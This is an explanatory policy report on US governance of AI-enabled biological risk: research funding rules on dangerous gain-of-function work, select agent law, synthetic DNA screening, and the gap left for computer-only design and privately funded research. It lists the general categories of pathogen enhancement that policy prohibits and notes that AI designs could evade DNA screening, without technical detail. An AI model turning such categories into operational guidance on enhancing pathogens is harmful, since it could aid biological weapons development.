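# Who sets the rules for AI-enabled biological risk: the frameworks for research, models and synthetic DNA, and the gaps between them

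## What is being assessed, and which bodies can make a binding rule

AI-enabled biological risk is the chance that artificial intelligence will help someone design, make or release a harmful biological agent, on purpose or by accident. Two older fields deal with the biological side. Biosafety means preventing accidental infections and leaks in laboratories that handle pathogens and toxins, and biosecurity means preventing the theft, deliberate release or misuse of those materials. Officials wrote many of the rules in both fields for laboratories, freezers and parcels, before today's AI systems existed. No single body assesses the whole risk. Separate authorities oversee experiments, AI models, synthetic DNA, controlled pathogens and exports, so anyone planning work has to find out which of them oversee it.

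All of these authorities have to cope with dual-use research, which is done for legitimate ends but has results or products that someone could also use to cause harm. The term implies no bad intent and covers a great deal of ordinary biology. Genetic engineering, for example, lets scientists move a gene from one organism into another. Manufacturers make insulin for people with diabetes by putting the human insulin gene into a microbe, which then produces the hormone. The same technique can move genes that would make a microbe more harmful. *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism* (National Research Council, 2004) argued that governments could not physically lock away biological technology as they do the material for nuclear weapons, because the knowledge and equipment had already spread around the world.

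### What a rule can attach to

Suppose a laboratory wants a longer-acting insulin. Its scientists ask an AI model, which its developer trained on a large collection of known protein sequences, to propose altered versions of the protein. They order DNA that encodes the most promising version, put it into a microbe, and measure what the microbe produces. If the result looks good, they send a sample and the design file to a partner abroad. A rule could apply to the model, the training data, the experiment, the physical material (here the DNA and the microbe), or the transfer of any of these. None of these stages would raise concern for insulin, but work on a dangerous pathogen would go through the same stages, and a different person might be responsible for each one.

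US federal rules cover these stages unevenly. For materials, the select agent rules regulate who may possess, use and transfer the pathogens and toxins on a government list. For experiments, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (July 2026) covers plans to make a dangerous agent, even if the design came from in silico research (work done wholly on a computer). It does not cover purely computational work unless a country, institution or person "of concern" takes part. A November 2026 policy on synthetic DNA orders places duties on DNA suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on the developers of AI models, according to *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research arm of the US Congress. In one of the better-known restrictions on training data, the developers of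 Evo 2, an AI model of genomes, voluntarily left out viruses known to infect humans.

The rules concentrate on the physical stages because a design on a computer infects nobody until someone makes it, and it may well fail when they do. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, a review of the field (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), identified no published study as of September 2026 in which AI had designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments had confirmed the result. But a late check works only if somebody recognises the danger. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement and standards agency, has warned that AI could design sequences of concern (stretches of DNA or RNA that call for extra checks when ordered because they are linked to a dangerous pathogen or toxin) that current screening tools would miss.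 That warning is probably the best argument for having rules on models and data as well.

### General-purpose models and biological design tools

Two kinds of AI model are relevant. A general-purpose model, usually a large language model such as those behind chatbots, can do many kinds of task, including biological ones. It can find and combine scientific literature, help plan experiments, write code and suggest why a procedure failed. A biological design tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, that predicts or designs biological molecules or systems. A user might supply part of a protein and receive a complete one, or ask which mutations would make a protein more stable.

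People make requests of a general-purpose model in words, so its developer can train it to refuse some of them. Most biological design tools take in sequences or structures, with no statement of what the user intends to do with them. Chan and colleagues argue that refusal training therefore transfers poorly to such tools, and that safety depends mostly on outside controls, above all on who gets access. A rule written for a few large AI companies would also miss most of these tools. The review cites a count of 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, with almost as many released in 2023 and 2024 as in the previous four years. Of 57 leading tools that the analysts examined closely, 82.5% had at least one open-source component.

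In practice, however, the boundary between general-purpose models and specialised biological tools is less clear. Developers now connect the two, so a scientist can state a goal in plain English and the model will run the biological software. Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, has designed protein binders (proteins that attach to a chosen target), which experiments then validated. A legal definition based on a model's training data could misclassify such a system.

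### Kinds of authority, ranked by force

The Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024) divides US oversight into laws that carry penalties, policies that become binding through the terms of a grant, and self-governance. A finer ranking is useful in practice, because two documents that both look like rules can have very different consequences for a person who ignores them.

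Federal statutes are at the top of the hierarchy. They bind everyone they cover, whoever funds the work, and a breach can bring civil or criminal penalties. Congress laid the basis for the current controls on dangerous pathogens in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 and the Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002.

Regulations come next. An agency writes them under a power granted by Congress, and they have the force of law within the limits of that power. The main example in biology is the select agent regulations, which the Department of Health and Human Services and the Department of Agriculture run jointly through registration, inspections and inventory checks. Any private company or university that keeps a listed pathogen has to comply.

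A funding condition binds only those who take a government's money, and agencies enforce it chiefly by withdrawing that money. But the condition can also cover work the government doesn't fund. The GAO's *Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, gives the example of the safety guidelines of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. An institution that accepts any NIH money for work with recombinant or synthetic DNA or RNA must follow the guidelines in all its work of that kind, whoever pays for it.

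Executive Order 14292, the White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), requires agencies to write into every life-science grant and contract that a violation may end the recipient's current funding and bar it from receiving more for up to five years. One scientist's violation may count against the whole institution. Recipients must also agree that their compliance is "material" to the government's decision to pay them. The term comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses from people who obtain federal money by false statements. A laboratory that knowingly gives a false certification therefore risks having to pay those damages as well as losing its grant.

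A technical standard describes how to do something, such as how a supplier should test its screening software, but it isn't binding on its own. It becomes binding when a law, contract or funding condition requires people to meet it, and any penalty comes from that law, contract or condition. For example, under the November 2026 screening policy, NIST writes the standards and test methods, while recipients of federal life-science funding must buy from certified suppliers.

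Guidance is advice from an official body. The standard US handbook on laboratory safety, *Biosafety in Microbiological and Biomedical Laboratories*, is guidance, so departing from it is not in itself illegal. However, some agencies require recipients of certain grants to follow it. Whether a document is binding can therefore depend on the terms of a grant as well as on the document itself.

Voluntary commitments are the weakest of all, because they bind an organisation only for as long as it chooses. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, published a framework in May 2026 that describes how it assesses and reduces several risks, including biological ones. Members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group of DNA suppliers, follow a common protocol for checking orders and customers. A firm that breaks such a commitment may lose its reputation or its membership of a group,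 but it faces no legal penalty unless a law or contract separately requires it to keep the commitment.

Executive orders are hard to place in this ranking. A president uses one to instruct federal agencies, and the 2025 order creates no right that anyone could enforce against the government in court. The order affects laboratories through the grant terms that agencies write.

### The gap in US law

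The Congressional Research Service reported in August 2024, and again in November 2026, that the United States has no overarching federal law on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable legal penalties, apart from the select agent rules, which cover only certain agents and toxins. Between the two reports, the White House issued an executive order and two new policies. These did not change the conclusion, because policies of this kind work through funding, and privately funded research remains largely outside them.

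The finding concerns the oversight of laboratories and research. Other laws still apply to work with agents outside the select agent list. Developing a biological weapon is a federal crime, and export controls apply whether or not a laboratory takes federal money. But for a privately funded laboratory that works with an unlisted agent, most of the documents it consults may be only advisory. The U.S. Government acknowledges this limit in a footnote to the July 2026 policy, saying that stopping all dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research by all US entities would require further statutory action. The policy defines DGOF research as work that has or risks one of seven listed outcomes in a biological agent and could seriously harm society.

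*Establishing a national biosafety and biosecurity agency for the United States* proposes closing the gap with a single agency that would run the select agent program, the dual-use policies and DNA screening, and would cover research regardless of who funds it. The Risky Research Review Act, a more modest Senate bill, would create a board to review high-risk research proposals, but only those seeking federal money. The argument against a broad statute goes back at least to the 2004 committee, which warned that even the select agent laws, if too restrictive, could hold back the vaccines and diagnostic tests needed to defend against disease. A statute is also harder to amend than a policy when the science changes, though the events of 2025 suggest that easily changed policies can create problems for the people who have to follow them.

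### From the 2004 report to the 2024 policy

US policy on dual-use research largely descends from *Biotechnology Research in an Age of Terrorism*, a 2004 report by the National Research Council, then the working arm of the National Academies. The report found that no national or international body had the authority to weigh an experiment's potential for misuse against its benefits before the work began. It proposed prior review for seven classes of "experiments of concern", each defined by the kind of result, such as a pathogen that spreads more easily, rather than by a fixed list of organisms.

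The committee wanted to build the review process on the roughly 400 institutional biosafety committees that were already checking genetic-engineering experiments under the NIH guidelines. These biosafety committees would look at proposals first and pass the difficult ones to a national committee at NIH. Journals would police publication themselves. The committee also recommended a national advisory board to guide the system, and it cautioned that US controls would give little protection unless other countries adopted similar ones.

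The government created that board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), in March 2004. Months later, *Biosecurity a no-show* (Miller, 2004) reported that the board had no members and had never met. Its first meeting was in June 2005. Under an early *NSABB Charter* from the Department of Health and Human Services, the board was to advise the health secretary, the director of NIH and other agencies on the oversight of dual-use research. Congress gave the board a basis in statute in December 2022, according to a note in the U.S. Code, but its role is still to advise.

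The board also appears to have been fairly inactive recently. Its official NIH web page, *National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB)*, listed five voting members out of a possible 25 in September 2026, and no meeting after November 2024. The board's current assignment is to recommend ways of handling risks from in silico research, biological design tools and datasets. That assignment still refers to the 2024 research policy, which the government has since replaced.

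Four policies followed. The first, in 2012, covered federal oversight of "dual use research of concern", the subset of dual-use research that someone could directly misapply to do serious and widespread damage. A companion policy in 2014 set out what research institutions had to do. In 2017 the White House added guidance on how departments should review proposals to create, transfer or use enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. A 2024 policy put both kinds of research under one review process and potentially widened the range of work that counted as dual-use research of concern. It was due to take effect on 6 May 2025.

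*Understanding biosafety practitioner perspectives* (Gillum, Knight and Vogel, 2025) analysed two days of discussion in October 2024 among 45 biosafety officers, compliance staff and researchers. Participants supported the policy's aims but found its key terms unclear and its requirements unfunded. One said that those responsible "literally don't know how to apply this". Some feared that research would move to places with less oversight, since the policy applied only to federally funded work. The participants were invited, and the policy was not yet in force, so the study is evidence of what practitioners expected, not of how the policy would have worked.

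### Executive Order 14292

On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to start, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292. The order directed the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to revise or replace the policy, though Gillum and colleagues describe it as rescinding the policy. The order also directed OSTP to issue guidance for agencies to immediately end their funding of dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries without adequate oversight. Further guidance was to cover suspending federally funded DGOF research generally, at least until the new policy was ready.

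The order set three main deadlines, and the dates below follow from counting the days:

- Within 90 days, by 3 August 2025, OSTP had to revise or replace the 2024 framework for screening orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. The White House released the new policy on 5 November 2026, fifteen months late.
- Within 120 days, by 2 September 2025, it had to revise or replace the 2024 research policy, with stronger independent oversight, enforcement terms and public reporting. The replacement is dated 20 July 2026.
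- Within 180 days, by 1 November 2025, it had to develop and implement a strategy for research without federal funding, and send the president a proposal for legislation wherever existing powers fell short. The July 2026 policy still leaves these questions for an interagency working group to explore.

Institutions had meanwhile prepared for a policy that was no longer coming. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* (2025) reports that within two days NIH had stopped accepting new applications for DGOF research and withdrawn its instructions for the 2024 policy. By 9 May no other federal agency had told its grant holders what to do. The longest gap concerns private research. Funding conditions cannot regulate it, so the president asked for a strategy and, if necessary, a bill.

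The table lists the main US bodies as of November 2026. CAISI, in the NIST row, is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing body.

| Body | What it governs | Instrument | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Congress | Whatever it legislates on; in this field chiefly select agents | Statute | Everyone within the statute's terms |
| Departments of Health and Human Services and of Agriculture (Federal Select Agent Program) | Possession, use and transfer of listed pathogens and toxins | Regulation with legal penalties | Anyone who holds, uses or transfers them, whoever pays |
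| Departments of Commerce and State | Exports of controlled goods and technology | Regulation with legal penalties | Exporters, including laboratories |
| OSTP | Federal policy on high-risk research and on DNA screening | Government-wide policy | Federal agencies; laboratories through the terms of their awards |
| NIH and other federal funders | Research they pay for, and some other work at the same institutions | Funding condition | Institutions and researchers who take the money |
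| Independent review body under the July 2026 policy | Proposals for federal money that could lead to a DGOF outcome | Recommendation to the funder | Nobody directly |
| Institutional biosafety committees | Genetic-engineering experiments at their own institution | Review under the NIH guidelines | Researchers at that institution |
| NIST, including CAISI | Methods for testing DNA suppliers and equipment; tests of AI models | Technical standards and testing | Nobody, unless a law, policy or contract requires compliance |
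| NSABB | Questions that the government refers to it | Advice | Nobody |
| International Gene Synthesis Consortium | Checks on DNA orders and customers | Industry protocol | Its members |
| AI developers | Their own models | Voluntary commitment, unless a law requires more | Themselves |

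## Getting a laboratory project reviewed under the US research policy

Under the US government policy dated 20 July 2026 and released on 28 July, federal agencies may not fund dangerous gain-of-function (DGOF) research. They may fund potential DGOF research, which could lead to one of the same outcomes, but only after a federal body has reviewed it. Before applying for a grant, a scientist therefore has to work out whether the project counts as DGOF research, potential DGOF research or neither.

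### Deciding whether a project is covered

The principal investigator, meaning the scientist who leads the project, makes the first judgement. A project is DGOF research if it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving at least one of seven outcomes in a biological agent, and could also have "significant negative societal consequences". The outcomes are:

1. making the agent's effects more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms (hypothetical life forms built from mirror images of natural molecules);
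2. disrupting useful immunity to the agent, or the effectiveness of a vaccine against it;
3. making the agent resistant to the drugs or other measures that doctors, vets or farmers use against it, or harder to detect;
4. making it more stable, more transmissible or easier to spread;
5. changing which species or tissues it can infect;
6. making a population of people, animals or plants more susceptible to it;
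7. creating or recreating an eradicated or extinct agent.

Wain-Hobson (2026) points out in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* that most of the list goes back to the National Research Council's 2004 report.

On their own, the seven outcomes would cover a lot of routine microbiology. "Biological agent" means any microorganism, infectious material or toxin that can harm a living thing, spoil food or water, damage equipment or degrade the environment. A student who selects common gut bacteria for resistance to an antibiotic may well produce the third outcome. The policy therefore relies almost entirely on the phrase about societal consequences to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones.

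The policy defines such a consequence as an event with substantially negative effects on public health, agriculture, the economy, national security, the environment or a similarly critical area. Examples include a surge in hospital admissions that stops the health system from working properly and a loss of trade in an important farm commodity. The effects can include an "information hazard", so a project might qualify because of its published results, even if nothing escaped from the laboratory. The definition gives no threshold in deaths, cases or money.

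The investigator also has to judge likelihood. An outcome counts as potential if experts in the field would expect it with "non-trivial likelihood", which excludes results that are technically possible but highly unlikely. However, the policy doesn't define the "substantial risk" that turns reviewable research into prohibited research. A law firm's note to clients, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research and Restricts Certain International Projects* (Baer, 2026), advises institutions to have a defensible procedure for telling the two apart.

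### From the written attestation to the funding decision

Before submitting a proposal for federal life-science funding, the investigator must attest in writing to the result of this assessment, even if the answer is "no". The institution confirms that it has evaluated the proposal, and its designated contact for DGOF research certifies that the application is accurate and truthful. The funding agency then checks the investigator's answer and may disagree with it.

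If the project may be DGOF or potential DGOF research, the investigator takes it to the institutional review entity before applying. The entity is a committee of at least five people who know enough life science to review such work and have no conflict of interest in the project. The policy encourages institutions to include local residents and members of the biosafety committee. The investigator and the review entity write an initial risk-benefit analysis for the funder.

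The policy is unclear about which institutions need such a committee. One part requires one only at institutions that propose or support federally funded work with DGOF potential. Another requires every institution that receives federal life-science funding to set one up within 180 days, which would include a small college whose only federal grant is for plant ecology. Until agencies settle the point, planning for the broader requirement is safer. Baer also warns against assuming that an existing biosafety committee will qualify.

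Those biosafety committees may soon have more to do, because NIH (2026) has proposed a separate biosafety policy that would replace its current guidelines on genetic engineering and cover all biohazards. NIH took comments on the proposal until 19 October. If the policy is adopted, a vaccine project could need approval from a biosafety committee for safe handling and from the review entity for DGOF risk.

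If the agency is seriously considering the proposal, it asks for a full risk-benefit assessment and a risk mitigation plan. The plan can include tighter cybersecurity, limits on laboratory access, controls on technology transfers and advance notice to journals. It must also include any changes to the experiment needed to ensure that no DGOF research takes place. In ordinary biosafety planning, a laboratory accepts a hazard and contains it, but better containment doesn't make a DGOF experiment eligible for funding.

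The agency passes these documents to the independent third-party review body, a single panel for the whole federal government. Its members are officials and outside experts in fields ranging from molecular biology and veterinary medicine to ethics and law enforcement. Intelligence and defence agencies can also supply information. The panel is independent of the applicant but has little independence from the government, because the funding agencies establish it and officials sit on it.

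The panel should give its recommendation within 90 calendar days of receiving the materials, "to the extent practicable". The institution's own assessment takes additional time. Senior agency officials, but not investigators, can request an expedited review, which should take no more than 30 days, for work that is critical to national security or that responds directly to a declared health or agricultural emergency. The officials must first consult the White House science office and the national security adviser, and the expected benefits must exceed the risks.

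The funding agency makes the final decision. If it makes an award, the investigator and the review entity must accept the mitigation plan as a term of the grant. The review panel publishes a yearly account of its recommendations, leaving out sensitive information.

### When to stop, and the penalties

An award does not end the assessment, because experiments can give results that nobody expected. What the investigator has to do depends on how serious the new risk is:

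- If a project that the federal panel never reviewed begins to look like potential DGOF research, the investigator should halt it, carry out a risk-benefit analysis with the review entity and inform the funder.
- If the risk rises in a project that the panel did review, the investigator should halt it and ask whether the mitigation plan needs changing or the project needs another review. The review entity also checks these projects at least once a year.
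- If any funded project may now meet the definition of DGOF research itself, the investigator must stop immediately and notify the institutional contact, the review entity and the funder within 24 hours.

The word "may" in the last case means that the investigator has to report a suspicion without waiting for the experiment to confirm it.

As in the executive order, the penalties are loss of current funding and up to five years without new funding. They can also follow a failure to "recognize and report" DGOF research that nobody had anticipated, so both lies and honest oversights can be penalized. The review panel may audit a random sample of up to 25% of negative attestations each year, but it could audit very few.

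A false attestation can also lead to damages under the False Claims Act. The Act covers only "knowing" falsehoods, but it counts reckless disregard for the truth as knowledge. A scientist who records sound reasons for answering "no" is therefore in a much better position than one who only ticks the box, even if a reviewer later disagrees with both. Baer notes that the wording of each award will determine which attestations, progress reports and invoices carry this risk.

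### Working with laboratories abroad

The policy restricts two kinds of research outside the United States, under the heading of "international research of concern".

Agencies may not fund life-science research that involves an entity of concern. The ban covers research in a country of concern, and research anywhere else outside the United States by an institution or person of concern. It applies even if the experiment is safe, so a harmless study of soil bacteria would be ineligible if it took place in a country of concern. The wording doesn't cover work that a person of concern does inside the United States, although other research-security rules might.

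If research in the rest of the world could reasonably threaten public health, safety, the economy or national security, and the country's oversight does not ensure compliance with US standards, the funder must assess the threat and the institution's ability to supervise the work. The funder can then approve or refuse the work. Baer points out that the policy has no uniform criteria for this assessment and no explanation of how a foreign laboratory could correct a deficiency.

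Investigators must name their key personnel and foreign collaborators in the proposal and report any later changes. A collaborator who moves to another institution during the grant can therefore change the project's status.

### How the rules developed from 2012 to 2024

The earlier policies relied much more on lists. The 2012 policy on dual use research of concern applied to 15 agents and toxins and seven types of experiment. Its 2014 companion used the same lists and introduced the institutional review entity. The 2017 guidance instead defined enhanced potential pandemic pathogens by how easily they spread and how severe a disease they cause.

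The 2024 policy combined the two approaches. Category 1 kept a list but made it much longer, with all the select agents and many other high-risk pathogens. Category 2 covered pathogens with pandemic potential. COGR, an association of research universities and institutes, explained that Category 2 projects also needed approval from a committee of the Department of Health and Human Services.

| | 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
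|---|---|---|
| Agents covered | Category 1: listed agents and toxins. Category 2: pathogens with pandemic potential, or that the work could give such potential | Any biological agent |
| Type of work | Category 1: nine listed outcomes. Category 2: making such a pathogen more dangerous to people, or recreating an extinct one | Seven listed outcomes |
| Further test | Category 1: whether someone could misapply the results with little or no modification | Whether the work could have significant negative societal consequences |
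| Review | Institution and funder, plus a departmental committee for Category 2 | Institution and funder, plus one federal panel for potential DGOF research |
| Most restrictive result | The funder refuses the project or adds conditions | No federal money for any DGOF research |
| Follow-up | For NIH awards, yearly reports for Category 1 and twice-yearly reports for Category 2 | Review by the institution at least yearly; notice within 24 hours if DGOF research may be occurring |

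Comparisons of how well the two policies work are mostly guesswork, because NIH dropped the 2024 policy's paperwork almost as soon as it was due to start, and the 2026 system has no record of completed reviews.

### One project under both policies

Suppose a team has a promising vaccine against a virus that infects people but barely affects mice. To test whether the vaccine protects against illness, the team wants to adapt the virus to make mice ill. Vaccine developers often do this.

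Under the 2024 policy, the team would first check whether the virus was on the list. If it wasn't listed and had no pandemic potential, the project would probably need no review under that policy. If it was listed, a change in the species it can infect would count as one of the nine outcomes, and the institution would ask whether someone could misapply the results. If so, the project would fall into Category 1 and could go ahead with a mitigation plan and the funder's approval. The stricter Category 2 would apply only if the virus had pandemic potential, or might gain it, and the team could reasonably expect the adaptation to make it more dangerous to people, though adapting a virus to mice may make it less so.

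Under the 2026 policy, the team can no longer rely on the list. The virus is a biological agent, and the team is trying to change its host range, which is the fifth outcome. The attestation then depends on whether the work could seriously harm society. If the adapted virus is likely to be weaker in people, and people already have immunity or good treatments, the investigator has a reasonable case for a negative attestation.

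If the virus causes severe disease and nobody can say how the adapted version would behave in people, a literal reading of the policy makes the project DGOF research, which no review can approve. It would not go to the federal panel as potential DGOF research, because that category is for work that *could* lead to a listed outcome, and this team is *seeking* one. The policy's definition of "has the potential" excludes highly unlikely results, but it may not apply to the words "could result in significant negative societal consequences", so even a very small chance of a disaster might be enough to meet that condition.

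Reviewers would have to consider the vaccine's benefits, because a footnote requires them to weigh a project's contribution to medical countermeasures, such as vaccines and drugs, against its possible harm. The policy also states that it doesn't prohibit the development of essential medical products, but it doesn't explain how to weigh benefits against harm. The team could try to redesign the study, perhaps by using mice bred to be susceptible to the unmodified virus. It would still have to ask whether a laboratory colony is an "animal host population" under the sixth outcome. An agency would probably say that it isn't, but the policy doesn't settle the question.

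### Lists against consequences

A biosafety officer can check a list in minutes, and officers at two universities will get the same answer. The new test requires predicting an experiment's consequences, so two competent committees could classify the same experiment differently. The policy also creates work for people whose research is far from dangerous, because an institution with federal life-science funding has to evaluate all its life-science projects. Baer notes that the policy does not specify how thorough the first check must be or when institutions must finish it.

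On the other hand, lists miss unforeseen threats. Wain-Hobson welcomes the new approach because no number of lists could cover everything that biology will produce. A newly discovered virus, or one designed with AI, may have no name to list. Lists also catch harmless work on dangerous organisms. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), a summary for a federation of biological research societies, describes the change as a move from a limited list of pathogens to the potential consequences of the research. This is accurate for Category 1, but the 2017 guidance and Category 2 already judged pathogens by their properties.

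Agencies could combine a list with a test of consequences by publishing examples of projects that clearly need no review, examples that clearly do, and a procedure for the rest. *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a working paper from the research organisation RAND, recommends a similar approach, in which human experts and AI systems could both apply an open decision-making framework with defined criteria for DGOF research. That would recover some of the lost consistency without returning to a closed list, provided that agencies updated the criteria.

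### The deadlines, and the research still on hold

The main deadlines run from 20 July 2026:

- By 18 October 2026 (90 days), funding agencies had to establish the federal review panel.
- By 17 November 2026 (120 days), they had to issue guidance to research institutions, and officials had to draw up the list of entities of concern and publish it "as appropriate".
- By 16 January 2027 (180 days), institutions must have their review entity, institutional contact and annual training in place, and agencies should have put the new terms into their awards.

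The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to issue the guidance, but its section on implementation gives them 120. Perhaps the shorter deadline is for general advice to institutions and the longer one for each department's internal rules, but the policy doesn't explain the difference. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice to grant applicants, uses the 120-day deadline, which is why some news reports described the policy as taking effect in mid-November.

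The date matters most to scientists whose work has been on hold since 2025. That June, NIH's *Terminating or Suspending Dangerous Gain-of-Function Research* (2025) put the executive order's funding restrictions into practice. The restrictions applied even to collaborations that received no NIH money, according to a University of Maine summary.

The release of the new policy did not lift the suspension. NIH can process the projects it has flagged only after agencies issue their guidance and set up the review system. An institution must also have its own procedures in place before it can send a potential DGOF proposal to a funder, so a laboratory could still be waiting for its university after the federal system is ready.

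In early September 2026, NIH's *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy* page still listed the flagged research as paused. A newsletter that the law firm Jones Day (2026) published on 17 November, the day the guidance was due, described the policy without mentioning any guidance or a working review panel. This is weak evidence of a delay, since the newsletter covered the policy in only one paragraph. A scientist with a paused project needs to confirm with the funder that the guidance and the panel are both in place, because funding doesn't resume just because the deadline has passed.

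### The complaint of vagueness and the government's case

The policy's critics include Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has argued for tighter controls on risky pathogen research. He said its implementation could range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). The vaccine example above supports his point, because the result depends on how one or two words are read. Another critic quoted in the SEJ piece thought the policy was meant to discourage infectious-disease research in general.

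The American Society for Microbiology objects that the policy defines the research too broadly, and warns that stopping it would weaken the country's response to future outbreaks, according to *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* from CIDRAP, the University of Minnesota's infectious-disease centre. The society's chief strategy officer would rather see investment in safe facilities and training. The society represents scientists who depend on these grants, though this doesn't make the objection wrong. Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026) quotes a consultant, Brenna Doran, who asks what specific gap another oversight committee would fill.

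The government replies that some categories of research are too dangerous to pursue under any safeguards. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that NIH director Jay Bhattacharya makes this case. He also argues that the whole biomedical research system must assess and monitor risk, and that scientists, institutions and funders must answer for their evaluations. In NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), he calls the policy the first explicit prohibition on DGOF research. A prohibition also answers part of Doran's question, since a committee that can only attach conditions to an experiment may never reject one.

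The argument is strong for extreme cases, such as deliberately making a lethal virus spread more easily between people. It is much weaker for the many less extreme projects where scientists can't tell in advance whether their work is permitted. Gillum and colleagues heard similar complaints about vagueness in the 2024 policy, even though it included lists. But an unclear term does more damage when it determines whether research is banned than when it only determines who reviews the paperwork.

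### Private research and the bills in Congress

A company that takes no federal money does not have to follow any of these steps. The policy strongly encourages it to adopt equivalent procedures and warns that not doing so may affect its eligibility for federal funds later. That warning will matter little to a company that never intends to apply for them.

A university with federal life-science grants must look for DGOF and potential DGOF research in all its laboratories and report any privately funded cases to its main federal funder each year. The policy encourages the university to stop privately funded DGOF research but does not require it to. So a donor could still pay for an experiment that the government would refuse to fund, provided the university reported it and no other law prohibited it.

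The Risky Research Review Act would not close this gap, because its Life Sciences Research Security Board would oversee only federal funding, according to the official summary in CongressDocket's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025). The bill's main advantage over the 2026 policy, which a future president could withdraw, is that only Congress could abolish the board. According to BillTrack50, a legislation tracker, the bill would authorise $30 million a year from 2026 to 2035 and allow penalties that include suspension of funding, exclusion from future awards and discipline for government employees.

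Senator Rand Paul, a Republican, introduced the bill in March 2025 with Senator Gary Peters, a Democrat, as co-sponsor. The Senate homeland security committee approved it by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025 (Herrin, *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*). The House has a companion bill. The Senate bill went on the Senate calendar on 17 September 2025, and CongressDocket listed no further action as of June 2026. An earlier version also passed the committee but never received a floor vote (Washington Examiner, *Rand Paul pandemic research bill breezes through Senate homeland security committee*, 2025). The current bill will lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

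## Work done only on a computer: biological design tools and pathogen data

A project may fall outside the July 2026 research policy because it is privately funded or because all the work happens on a computer. For most people who build or use biological design tools, a short clause on in silico research determines whether the policy's restrictions apply.

Under the clause, the policy applies to any proposal that includes plans to create or modify a biological agent in a way that would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research, even if the agent began as a computer design. But purely computational research "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of concern". The U.S. Government says such research may include developing models and software, and using them "to design novel forms of biological agents". So under this policy, a scientist with a federal grant may design a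 new pathogen on a computer, but faces restrictions once they plan to make it.

### Where the line falls in a project

Suppose a university team wants to help vaccine makers update their vaccines as an influenza virus changes. The team gathers data on the virus, trains a model to predict how it might change, uses the model to generate likely future versions, and orders DNA for a few of them to test whether current vaccines still work. The table shows how the policy treats each stage if the team has federal funding and no entity of concern takes part.

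| Stage | Position under the July 2026 policy |
|---|---|
| Collecting published sequences | Not prohibited |
| Producing new data in the laboratory | Covered if the experiments could lead to one of the seven DGOF outcomes and seriously harm society |
| Training or adapting a model | Not prohibited |
| Designing new versions of the virus | Not prohibited |
| Proposing to make one of the designs | Covered if the result would be DGOF or potential DGOF research |
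| Ordering the DNA | Part of the plan to make the agent; the November 2026 screening policy also applies |
| Testing the virus | Covered on the same terms as any other experiment |

A computational team could easily overlook the second row. A laboratory that measures how hundreds of mutations affect a virus is doing an experiment, even if the experiment's only purpose is to produce training data for a model. The policy regulates that experiment but has no separate rule for the resulting dataset. If the project goes through federal review, its risk mitigation plan may restrict how the team shares information. Otherwise, the policy does not limit training a model on the data.

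A team that only writes software probably still has to complete the attestation, even though the policy does not prohibit its work. The policy's definition of life-science research includes genomics, proteomics and bioinformatics, and institutions with federal money must evaluate all their life-science research. The team should normally be able to answer "no" on DGOF research, because that means research "with a biological agent", and a design file is neither a microbe nor part of one. If the team later decides to test a design, the investigator should repeat the assessment before ordering any DNA and tell the funder that the project's aims have changed.

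The clause also doesn't cover a team that only publishes a design, even if another team makes it, because the first team never proposed to create anything. The second team needs approval only if it has federal money. The policy counts an "information hazard" as a possible harm to society, but the clause leaves out much of the research that could create one.

As with laboratory work, whether the ban on entities of concern applies depends on who takes part and where, even if the design is harmless. Its reach is less clear when a foreign laboratory downloads a published model. The download probably doesn't bring the original project under the ban, but joint development abroad could.

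### The interagency group

The policy does not regulate computational work, but it calls for OSTP, the White House science office, to convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. The policy gives this group no power to approve or stop a project, so Nextgov overstated its role in describing it as a new oversight body that will review how people use and develop the technology.

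The policy also sets no date for a first meeting, names no members and requires no public report. As of November 2026 there appears to be no public record of the group meeting, though it may have met without announcing it. The Congressional Research Service's 16 November briefing explains the computer-only clause but doesn't mention the group. OSTP must review the whole policy at least every four years and take new technology into account, so the group's findings could eventually lead to a change in the clause.

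### Earlier attempts to cover computational work

The 2024 *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* also left this research outside its compulsory review. It covered "In Silico Models and Computational Approaches" in a section of voluntary guidance, separate from the two categories that needed approval. The July 2026 policy replaced the 2024 policy, so an institution that relied on that guidance now has just the computer-only clause.

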